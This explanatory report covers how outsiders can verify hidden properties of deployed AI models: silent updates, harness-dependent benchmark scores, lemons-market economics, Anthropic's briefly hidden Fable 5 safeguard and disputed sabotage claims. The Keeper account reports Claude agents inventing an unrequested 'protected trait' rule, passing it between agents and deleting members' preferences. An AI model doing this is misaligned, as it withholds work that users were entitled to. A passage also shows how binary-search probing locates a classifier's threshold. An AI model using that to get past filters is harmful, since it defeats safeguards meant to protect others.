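# Hidden properties of deployed AI models and how far outsiders can verify them

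## What developers know about a model that others cannot see

A hidden property of an AI model is a fact about the model, or about the software around it, that outsiders cannot establish through ordinary use. Hidden properties often include the exact version that is running, its training data, the filters on its answers and its results in the developer's own safety tests. Hospitals, banks and government offices use large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. Many of them access a model over the internet without holding a copy, so they depend on what its owner tells them. Economists call this an information asymmetry, which means that one side of a deal knows something about the goods that the other side does not.

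Several companies can stand between the people who trained a model and the person who reads its answer. The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A host runs the model on its own servers and sells access. OpenAI is both developer and host when it sells access to GPT-5, while Microsoft is only the host when it sells access to the same model through its Azure cloud. An integrator builds the model into a product that it sells under its own name, and a deployer uses that product in its own work.

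*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes such a chain for a British hospital. One company makes a tool that examines lung X-rays for signs of cancer, and buys a voice recognition model from another company so that doctors can dictate their comments. The hospital buys the finished tool. The voice model is an embedded model, meaning that it runs inside another company's product, often unnamed.

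### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a clerk at that hospital asks an AI writing assistant to shorten a discharge letter. The integrator's software sends the text to a host with a model name. That name may be a snapshot, which is one fixed version, or an alias, whose underlying version can change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine developers and seven hosts disclose about such changes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the alias deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

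The host's software may then route the request, choosing among several models or settings. None of the nine developers discloses routing in the replies of its API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests. The host may also add hidden instructions (a "system prompt") to those the integrator has already written. The model then computes an answer from its weights, which the host may store at reduced numerical precision, and this can change the output. Together AI states the precision at which it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same weights, does not. Filters check the incoming request or the outgoing answer and can block either.

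The served system is everything that shapes a response. Abraham and Bucknall sort its parts into a model layer (the weights and their precision), a system layer (instructions, filters, routing, tools) and a surface layer (for instance, differences between a company's chatbot and its API). A change in any layer can alter behaviour. It is a silent update if the company does not publicly tie it to a named version and date.

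Where developer and host are separate companies, and no contract gives anyone more, the parties can observe roughly this much:

| Step | Developer | Host | Integrator | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias to snapshot | Knows which snapshots exist | Sets it | Sees the name the host reports | No | No |
| Routing | No | Sets it | No | No | No |
| Hidden instructions | No | Receives all of them | Knows its own | No | No |
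| Weights and precision | Knows the weights it released | Knows both | Only what the host discloses | No | No |
| Filters | No | Knows its own | Knows its own | May notice a refusal | May notice a refusal |
| Answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer that hosts its own model fills both of the first two columns. A regulator is outside the chain at every step and sees what the companies publish or what the law makes them hand over. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) states that each party generally sees only the components it manages, so typically nobody sees them all. Anyone can inspect the weights of an open model, but the instructions and filters that a company wraps around it can stay as opaque as those around a closed model.

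### What an outsider may want to know

Someone at the hospital who doubts the assistant could be asking which system it is, whether it has a claimed property, such as never inventing a dosage, or whether the company acts as it says, for example by keeping patients' letters out of its training data. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A careful test for invented dosages covers only the system tested, so if the host can swap the system overnight, the hospital has to check again the next morning which system it is using. A tester also cannot tell from the model's answers how the company behaves.

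Conduct is hardest to see where a developer uses a model only in its own work, which is called internal deployment, because there is no product, no customer and no API to query. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem that regulators can face. Whether a law covers a developer may depend on its training compute, its models' capabilities and how it uses them, but the regulator has no power to demand these facts until it has shown that the law covers the developer.

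Developers withhold some of what they know about their models, such as the text of system prompts and the training data. Outsiders can often only infer the training data from a model's output, according to *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a paper on language models in emergency services. Developers and hosts disclose other properties that outsiders cannot check. For example, an API's reply usually names the model that produced it, but Abraham and Bucknall found no public mechanism at any of the nine developers for customers to confirm that name. Publishing a withheld fact may therefore only turn it into a claim that outsiders cannot check. Disclosure still has some value because a company takes a risk when it puts a false statement in writing.

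Some properties of a model are unknown even to its developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes methods for measuring the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI as nascent. Developers cannot disclose what they have not found out, even if they have a duty to disclose. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a small example. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to settle open problems in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8% on a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games. The company's staff were puzzled and examined records of the games to find out why.

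### A score belongs to a system

The cause was largely the harness, the program that shows the model each state of the game and passes its moves back. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it (a step called compaction). With the same weights, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth as much output.

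OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then found a wide gap in its own tests of a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gives two headline results for GPT-6 Astra on the same non-public games. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000 in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000 in the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The reasoning-effort setting mattered far less than the harness. With that setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

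ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it tests every company's model through the same plain interface, and the adapter because it shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Neither score is the model's true score, so a buyer needs to know which setup is closer to the product on offer. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex, so those products are closer to the adapter setup. An integrator that calls the model without these settings may be selling a much weaker system under the same model name, and its customers could not tell from the name. Even ARC Prize, which ran the tests, could not read the reasoning that its adapter preserved.

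These scores measure game playing, but the mechanism is not specific to games. A refusal rate, for example, also depends on the particular combination of weights, instructions and filters tested.

### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, gave the standard account of what happens to a market in which sellers can see quality and buyers cannot. His example was the trade in second-hand cars, where a "lemon" is a car with hidden defects. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, has a simple version with two levels of quality, which can be applied to AI models using invented numbers.

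Suppose a safe model is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth 40 and costs 20. If buyers could tell them apart, both would sell, each at its own price, and every sale would leave buyer and seller 20 better off between them. Now suppose that buyers cannot tell. If s is the share of safe models on offer, a buyer who goes by averages will pay at most

100s + 40(1 − s) = 40 + 60s.

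If half the models are safe, the price is 70. Suppliers of safe models would lose 10 on every sale, so they leave. Buyers realise that only unsafe models remain, and the price falls to 40 or less. Suppliers of safe models stay only if 40 + 60s is at least 80, where s is the share of models that are safe, so s must be at least two thirds. Below that share, nobody can buy a safe model at any price, even though some buyers would gladly pay 90 for one and some suppliers would accept it.

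With many grades of quality, the result can be worse. In Akerlof's example, the quality x of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x. At a price p, only owners with x below p will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2. A buyer values that average car at 0.75p, which is less than the price. No car sells at any price, even though each one is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof also noted that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. A developer that spends an extra 60 on making its model safe therefore gets the same price as one that does not.

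*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how buyers behave in such a market. Each of 330 participants made thirty decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a skin image showed cancer. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or lemons, 15%. Without any information, people used the systems too little when three of the ten were lemons and too much when nine were. A label showing a system's test accuracy helped a good deal, even though a third of the lemons also had a high score. It helped less in the worst market, where three in four high-scoring systems were lemons. More information improved people's choices up to a point. With full information, they avoided the lemons but handed only about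 58% of decisions to good systems. Because the experiment held prices fixed and simulated the sellers, it cannot show whether good developers would leave a real market.

There are reasons to think that many would stay. A car owner sells once to a stranger, whereas a developer sells to the same customers month after month under a name they know. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences as institutions that counteract the problem, and a brand name lets a disappointed buyer retaliate by going elsewhere. This protects buyers only against faults they notice. A hospital will notice an assistant that garbles letters, but it may not notice one that leaks a record once in a million requests, and so would not punish the supplier for the leak. Published safety reports can serve as a signal, a costly act by which good sellers set themselves apart. According to the Academy's account, however,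 signalling works only if the signal costs good sellers sufficiently less than bad ones. If a careless developer can write the same report just as easily, buyers cannot use it to tell careful developers from careless ones.

Akerlof's model of the used-car market leaves out two features of AI. His seller knows the quality of the car, while a developer may not know about a defect in its own model. He also assumes that no one outside the sale is harmed. Suppose that each unsafe model in the example also does 30 worth of damage to strangers, by helping a fraudster, say. A fully informed buyer will still pay up to 40 for it and the supplier will still spend 20 on it, so each sale leaves the world 10 worse off. Better-informed buyers would therefore solve the lemons problem without preventing this harm. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), who are optimistic about insurance and auditing as remedies,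 include such unpriced harm to others in their account of AI risk as a market failure in *AI Governance through Markets*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks.

### How the gap causes harm

People apply test results to systems that the tests did not cover. Astra's 99.9% soon circulated beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as if both came from the same test. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and acknowledged that its own launch coverage had left this out. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a big jump, so the mismatched figures misled readers mainly about its size.

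The same mistake can matter more in a safety evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, its public report on the model's tests and safeguards, gives safety results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking". API customers use dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card showing which snapshot produced the results. A hospital that chooses a product based on those results cannot tell whether they apply to what it is buying. The mismatch can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports some dangerous capabilities as the highest result across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards.

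Deployers may also choose the wrong safeguards if they are mistaken about which ones are already in place. Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not have them. A company that tests its product on Azure and later moves to OpenAI's API loses filters it may never have known about. A company moving in the other direction gains filters that could block messages its staff need, such as a nurse's question about an overdose.

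Buying from an intermediary does not guarantee access to this information. *LLMs in the Real World* says that sellers of AI software do not necessarily understand how it works, and that engineers easily assume a large company's model must "work" because the company is selling it. *Information Flow* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, gives the example of an employer using AI to help choose among job applicants. To guard against bias, the employer might need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants, and only someone further up the supply chain can tell it that.

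When something goes wrong, it can be impossible to say whose component failed, and each supplier may find nothing wrong with its own. Neumann and Singh imagine a company chatbot for mental health support. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier classifies the combined text as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes a reply based on that result. The employee ends up with a formal report on file. The classifier may have been too sensitive, the database may have supplied too much, or both may have worked as designed and caused the problem only in combination.

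A person who sues over harm from an AI system is at a greater disadvantage. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven advantages that AI companies have over people seeking evidence from them, including access to the model, its data, internal documents, usage logs and the computing power to rerun it. Getting access to the model alone may not show why the system behaved as it did, because that behavior depends on more than the model. Some people never file a complaint at all. NTIA notes that people affected by an AI system's output may not know that one was used.

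### What developers do not know

Developers can also lack information that others have. NTIA writes that they may not know the settings in which others use their systems, and so may make inaccurate claims about the systems or leave out limitations that matter in those settings. A company that makes an image generator cannot do much about deepfakes unless it learns how others have adapted the generator and what harm has followed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes what developers, deployers and users know. Developers know a model's limitations and typical failures but not how people will use it. Deployers, who are often smaller and less technically capable, adapt it for the settings where harm occurs. Users best understand what they need from the model and what would happen if it failed, but may know nothing about the failures the developer has already seen.

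A developer that hosts its own model can see more, because requests and answers pass through its servers. Its logs would contain the clerk's letter and the shortened version, but no record of whether a doctor read it or a patient took the wrong dose. A developer that releases open weights, or sells through someone else's cloud, may not have even those logs. This limits what any duty on developers can achieve. Even if a developer published everything it knew about a model, the hospital would still lack an assessment of how that model performs in a hospital. Brown therefore wants information to flow in both directions, with deployers able to report problems to whichever supplier in the chain is best placed to fix them.

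People who accept all this still disagree about the remedy. Some want developers to keep certain properties confidential, some want public disclosure, and some would give auditors access to what the public does not see. Others favor technical proof, such as a chip's signed statement of the code and weights loaded on it, and others would check each use of AI and worry less about the model behind it. Much of the disagreement depends on three factual questions: whether outside queries can show which model is answering, whether testing can reveal a hidden property, and whether a buyer can find out which model is inside a product.

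## The case for keeping some properties confidential

Developers give two main reasons for keeping parts of a deployed system secret. A rival could copy a method once it is public, and someone who wants to misuse the system could get around a safeguard if they knew how it worked.

The familiar argument for confidentiality is that it protects trade secrets. A developer may spend months finding a good mix of training data, and a competitor that learns the mix gets the benefit without the expense. Once disclosed, the mix cannot be made secret again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models. Anthropic also withheld the model's size, architecture and training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article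 from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Evaluators also depend on secrecy, because a developer that had seen ARC Prize's private games could train a model on them.

The security argument is more specific to AI. Cryptographers prefer designs that stay secure even when an attacker knows everything except a short key, but the filters around a language model have no such key. A typical filter is a classifier, a program that checks whether a request belongs to a forbidden category. Anyone who learns exactly what it blocks can word a request to get past it.

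Each visible refusal helps a misuser work out where a classifier starts blocking requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misuser has 127 versions of a request, ordered from harmless to blatant, and that the classifier blocks every version beyond some point. That point can lie in 128 places. If refusals are visible, the misuser can find it in seven requests by trying the middle version, discarding half the range and repeating, because 2⁷ = 128. Now suppose that the system instead returns a weakened answer without notice. The misuser has to judge by quality, and ordinary answers sometimes fail too. If ordinary answers fail 40% of the time and weakened ones 60%, telling them apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction takes about 65 answers at each step, so the same search takes around 450 requests.

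A developer that expects people to probe a visible filter has to leave a margin by also blocking requests much less risky than the ones it worries about. The filter then wrongly refuses legitimate users whose work falls within that margin. A hidden filter needs less margin, so it can refuse fewer of these users. If that is right, a hidden filter is better for most honest customers as well as for the developer.

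To detect a hidden filter, an honest customer would need as many answers from the model as someone misusing it. A start-up whose training code keeps failing would need dozens to find out whether a filter was the cause, and it is less able to pay for them than a large rival laboratory, which is the more likely target of the filter.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried an invisible safeguard in June 2026. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and frontier AI development (work on the most capable models). Anthropic hid only the safeguards on frontier AI development. The programmer Simon Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the original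 319-page system card as saying that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". The restrictions on cybersecurity and biology were visible from the first day.

It applied to requests about topics such as systems that feed data to a model during training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, reproduces the card's list of possible methods. Prompt modification changes the user's text before the model reads it. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the host adds to the model's internal computations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training only a small number of its weights. With any of these methods, the user would see only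 a poor answer.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations, figures that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* repeats. But it could affect a few customers heavily. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30% of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1). AI developers probably send far more than average, so the real share was probably lower, but it could still have been large enough to spoil a project.

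Anthropic presented the restriction as a safety measure. It worried about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. It added that its terms already banned customers from building competing models with Claude, and that a technical restriction would also stop the developers most willing to break those terms. In a section heading of its revised card, Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", which fits a commercial motive at least as well.

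Objections came within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, a report for Fortune. Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the policy supported the charge that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

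In WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Will Brown of the AI start-up Prime Intellect pointed out that developers would not have known whether they were breaking Anthropic's rules, because they would not have been notified when a safeguard took effect. The design also worked against its own purpose. Anthropic described the safeguard in the card, which warned the people most likely to read a 319-page technical document, surely including its rivals, but not small developers who had not read it.

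Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the release. It kept the restriction but made it visible, and revised the card on 11 June. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers the classifier now goes to an older, less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the change), and the user sees a notice. Through the API, the request stops and the reply includes a coded reason, though customers can arrange for another model to answer instead.

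The spokesperson also acknowledged that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers. This is what we would expect from the argument about margins, which is partly supported by Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, visible from the start. After tests by outsiders, including the UK's AI Security Institute and participants in a bug bounty, Anthropic concluded that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A visible filter can therefore still be hard to defeat. But Anthropic had prioritized robustness and coverage over precision in order to launch sooner, and the filters were very broad. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the company's questions on biology and cybersecurity.

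Later figures suggest that developers can make visible filters narrower. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that blocks fell by about 55% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Anthropic's help page for two other models, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, lists frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. If so, a visible filter on AI development need not be overly broad. But both claims come from Anthropic, and neither compares the visible filter with the hidden one it replaced.

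The same help page describes another way to make probing expensive. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those over frontier AI development, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Honest users who trigger the filter by mistake also pay, but they know that it has stopped them.

### Two models under one name

Even visible fallbacks made Fable 5 hard for independent testers to measure, because a test's results could include answers from two models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how several organisations dealt with this. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into an index, found that about 8% of tasks fell back to Opus 4.8. It counted those answers and published a blended score of 64.9, which put Fable 5 in first place.

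Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one in which Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused and one in which each refusal counted as a failure. Fable 5's score on the company's overall index hardly changed, at 75.14% by the first method and 74.92% by the second. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% without the fallback answers, and its rank fell from second to 94th. A customer who looked only at the overall index would have missed this drop.

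Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks Fable 5 did alone from those Opus 4.8 took over in part or whole. The pass rate was 22.8% for the tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% for those Opus 4.8 took over. Across all tasks it was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

As with ARC Prize's two harnesses, neither kind of score is the true one. Testers could choose between them only because Anthropic's software recorded each switch, and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, they had to search a separate log to find the record. With the original hidden safeguard, there would have been no switch to record, so nobody outside Anthropic could have produced a second set of scores. Tests of AI research would have been affected most. An evaluator testing whether Fable 5 could speed up AI development might have mistaken a low score caused by the safeguard for a limit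 of the model.

ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of a different confidentiality problem. Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, so ARC Prize would have had to hand over private puzzles that it needs to keep secret.

### The sabotage claims of November 2026

Anthropic's brief use of an invisible safeguard became relevant again in late November, when developers claimed that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning work and other projects. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) and Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) covered the dispute. Most of the detail comes from Freedom Bunker, a website that reproduces the developers' posts but lacks the standing of an established newspaper. No independent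 investigation has confirmed the claims.

Astropulse, a pixel artist who builds image generators, compared a model that Claude had helped him build with one built using Google's Gemini 4 Neon. He reported that the Claude version still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the Neon version produced clean ones after 4,000. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus replied that the comparison was not side by side, because the Neon session had started from Claude's work. He asked for the session IDs, and Astropulse said he was collecting the material.

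Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, published more evidence. By his account, an engineer told Claude in October to test all the preferences about looks that members had listed, including skin tone. Claude's helper agents each worked on part of the task. One labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another added skin tone to the protected traits. Claude told the engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay, but hours later an agent deleted them while fixing the code. Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

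Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, disputed that Claude had done this silently. Claude had told the engineer that "the fix drops those preferences", and the summary for reviewers included a line about it. Kozloski answered that no human had read every line of the code and that nobody had asked for the rule.

Arbus's general answer was that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He attributed some of the complaints to what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Infobae reports that Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its internal work. The company advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones.

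The Keeper logs, if accurate, fit overcaution fairly well, since they show one agent inventing a rule and others passing it on. The case has little to do with the June safeguard, which targeted the development of large language models. A dating service's preferences fall well outside that scope, and a pixel-art generator probably does too. This explanation does not excuse the result, because Keeper's members lost their preferences whatever the cause.

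Complaints about AI research may also arise because the model simply failed to do the work. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites system card results in which Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A user could easily mistake that for deliberate obstruction.

Some of the evidence against Claude is weak because people gathered it by telling a model to look for problems, and a model with such instructions is likely to find some. Kozloski told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged his code. Another developer asked Neon to find "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and it classified 142 of 413 code changes as "security theater". Claude's own confessions are also weak evidence. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* reports that Drew Breunig, the founder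 of Cmpnd, pointed out that a chatbot may apologise even for a justified decision.

A fair test would first establish whether Claude does worse at machine learning than its general ability predicts. The tester would give Claude and several other models the same starting code, instructions and computing budget, and repeat each task many times, since any single run can fail by chance. Graders would score the results without knowing which model produced them. The tester would then repeat the process with ordinary programming tasks of similar difficulty. If Claude kept up with the others on those tasks and fell behind only on machine learning, that would be evidence of a specific weakness. An audit of existing code also needs a comparison. The auditing model should review code by Claude, other models and people, with the names removed and a neutral instruction, to show how much "sabotage" it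 finds in work that nobody suspects.

Even a clear gap in performance on machine learning tasks would not show what caused it. Playtech reports that Anthropic acknowledges having used training to limit some of Fable 5.2's abilities that could speed up AI development, and that, according to the model's documentation, ordinary programming is unaffected. Anthropic maintains that limiting an ability differs from secretly damaging a project. It does, but either could lower a model's score on AI research. To tell them apart, an outsider would need records that Anthropic holds: which classifiers fired in a given session, whether anything altered the prompt or the model's internal computations, and what behaviour the training rewarded.

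The claims would also be easier to confirm than to refute. A single authenticated log of a hidden intervention would show that Anthropic had used one. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent critic of restrictions on AI, asked the company for third-party benchmarks showing that Claude does not sabotage machine-learning research. Good results would apply only to the versions and tasks tested, and rare behaviour can take many queries to find. An auditor with confidential access to the logs and training records could check more than a benchmark can.

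Verdon's reason for asking was that it was "really hard to trust you guys given you've done this in the past". Anthropic's traffic estimate in June did not account for this loss of trust. Once a developer has secretly weakened answers, customers can suspect it of doing so again whenever they get a bad answer, and they have less reason to believe its denials. The old system card added to the confusion. Freedom Bunker found the original 9 June version still on Anthropic's website with no note of the later change, and on 27 November EconoTimes described the hidden controls as if they were still in force.

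### Hiding how a safeguard works, and hiding that it exists

The critics quoted here objected to the restriction itself, or to Anthropic's decision to hide it from the people it affected. None asked Anthropic to publish its classifiers or the thresholds that trigger them. A developer can keep secret how a safeguard works and still tell users when it has acted. Anthropic now does roughly this. Its help page lists the restricted subjects with examples, and its apps label each answer with the model that wrote it. The page also states that the classifiers use "a range of account trust signals", but doesn't list them.

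In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could legitimately refuse to help others develop frontier models, even if its reasons were partly competitive, but he called hiding the restriction "a serious mistake". In a note on WIRED's report, Willison welcomed the change to visible refusals but said that dropping these refusals altogether would be much better. Howard's objection concerns who gets to use the best models for AI research, so it would apply even if Anthropic announced the restriction openly. By 10 June, Anthropic no longer defended hiding the restriction from users.

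The limits that Anthropic trained into Fable 5.2 are harder to classify. The company has disclosed that they exist, whereas the June safeguard was secret to anyone who had not read the card. But a limit in the weights has no separate trigger that could set off a notice, so a developer who gets a poor answer about training a model still cannot tell whether the limit caused it.

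## The case for public disclosure

Anthropic disclosed that it had limited Fable 5.2's abilities. Supporters of public disclosure want the law to require such notices and make them more precise. Developers would have to publish the results of their safety tests, the fixed model version each test covered, the version each alias points to, and a dated log of changes to the served system. Buyers could then protect themselves, and regulators could compare what a developer did with what it had announced.

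With a reliable change log, the hospital with the AI writing assistant would know when to test again. It could repeat its check for invented dosages after each release and rely on the result until the next one. Without a log, it has to test on a schedule. The model behind deepseek-chat changed about once every two months. If the hospital tested monthly at that rate of change, it would run an unchecked version for about two weeks on average after each change and pay for tests in months when nothing had changed.

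Developers could publish these facts with little effort or risk. A developer already knows which version it is serving, and a log entry such as "classifier for biology requests updated, 3 May" reveals neither a trade secret nor the threshold that a misuser would need. Publication would also give small buyers information that they could never negotiate for in a contract. It would ease the lemons problem by letting buyers reward safer models.

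### Nine developers and seven hosts

Abraham and Bucknall measured how far current practice falls short of this. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models, and the link between safety tests and served models. A developer can earn up to 37 points. Four further questions apply only to hosts. A single rater scored nine developers and seven hosts using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely a second rater would have agreed.

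The developers' mean score was 16.4 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI has the most points (23), though Cohere's percentage is slightly higher because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. Meta came last with 8, but its API was in preview or behind a waiting list for part of the study, so the rater could not inspect some of it directly. The counts for individual questions are more telling than the totals:

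| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in its API | 9 |
| Public release notes or a change log | 8 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can keep using | 5 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| Notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| The exact snapshot that a safety evaluation covered | 1, in part |
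| A way for outsiders to match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

Abraham and Bucknall group the gaps into four "failure modes". In one, developers give models version names without guaranteeing that behaviour under a name will stay the same. For example, DeepSeek switched the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder to its new model V2.5, keeping both names so that customers' software would go on working. A customer that tested deepseek-chat in May 2024 and quoted the results a year later would have been describing a model no longer served under that name. DeepSeek recorded the changes in its public notes, so they were not strictly silent updates. Customers could have followed the changes by reading those notes, but the name in their own software would not have shown them.

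Change logs cover launches and prices in detail, but only three or four of the nine developers (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions. Seven of the developers run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which snapshot the chatbot is using. A regulator who tests the chatbot therefore cannot assume that the API inside a hospital's product behaves the same way.

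The remaining problem is that developers do not tie their safety evaluations to the versions they serve. Anthropic comes closest to doing so, stating in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot. A lack of testing does not explain the gap, since six developers compare the safety of new versions with that of earlier ones, and xAI's report on Grok 4.1 corrects an error in its previous figures.

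Six of the seven hosts scored three points out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two. Replicate has the strongest version naming in the sample. It identifies each model by a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them, and it keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall argue that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the model is bit-for-bit identical. This assumes that Replicate is running the files the hash identifies, since a customer cannot compute the hash on Replicate's servers. Still, Replicate's system shows that a host can give customers a permanent name for one exact version.

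### Terms that restrict testing

Buyers can run their own tests instead of relying on a developer's figures, but their contracts may restrict this. Six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid certain competing uses, and they could interpret those bans broadly enough to cover benchmarking.

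This is weaker evidence than the count of six suggests. A hospital that tests its own writing assistant is not building a rival model, and independent testers such as ARC Prize and Vals AI publish results for these companies' models. The clauses matter more to a tester with ties to a competitor. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and according to press reports at the time, benchmarking was one of Anthropic's concerns.

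A developer can publish a lot and still forbid outsiders from checking it. Cohere, for example, has the highest percentage on the scorecard and the most explicit ban on benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a set period.

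### What changed in Claude Code

The study could not show a silent update as it happened, because outsiders cannot see into a closed system. Anthropic documented one of its own. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful and less intelligent, and many suspected that the company was rationing computing power.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the quality problems to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April and called the earlier reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

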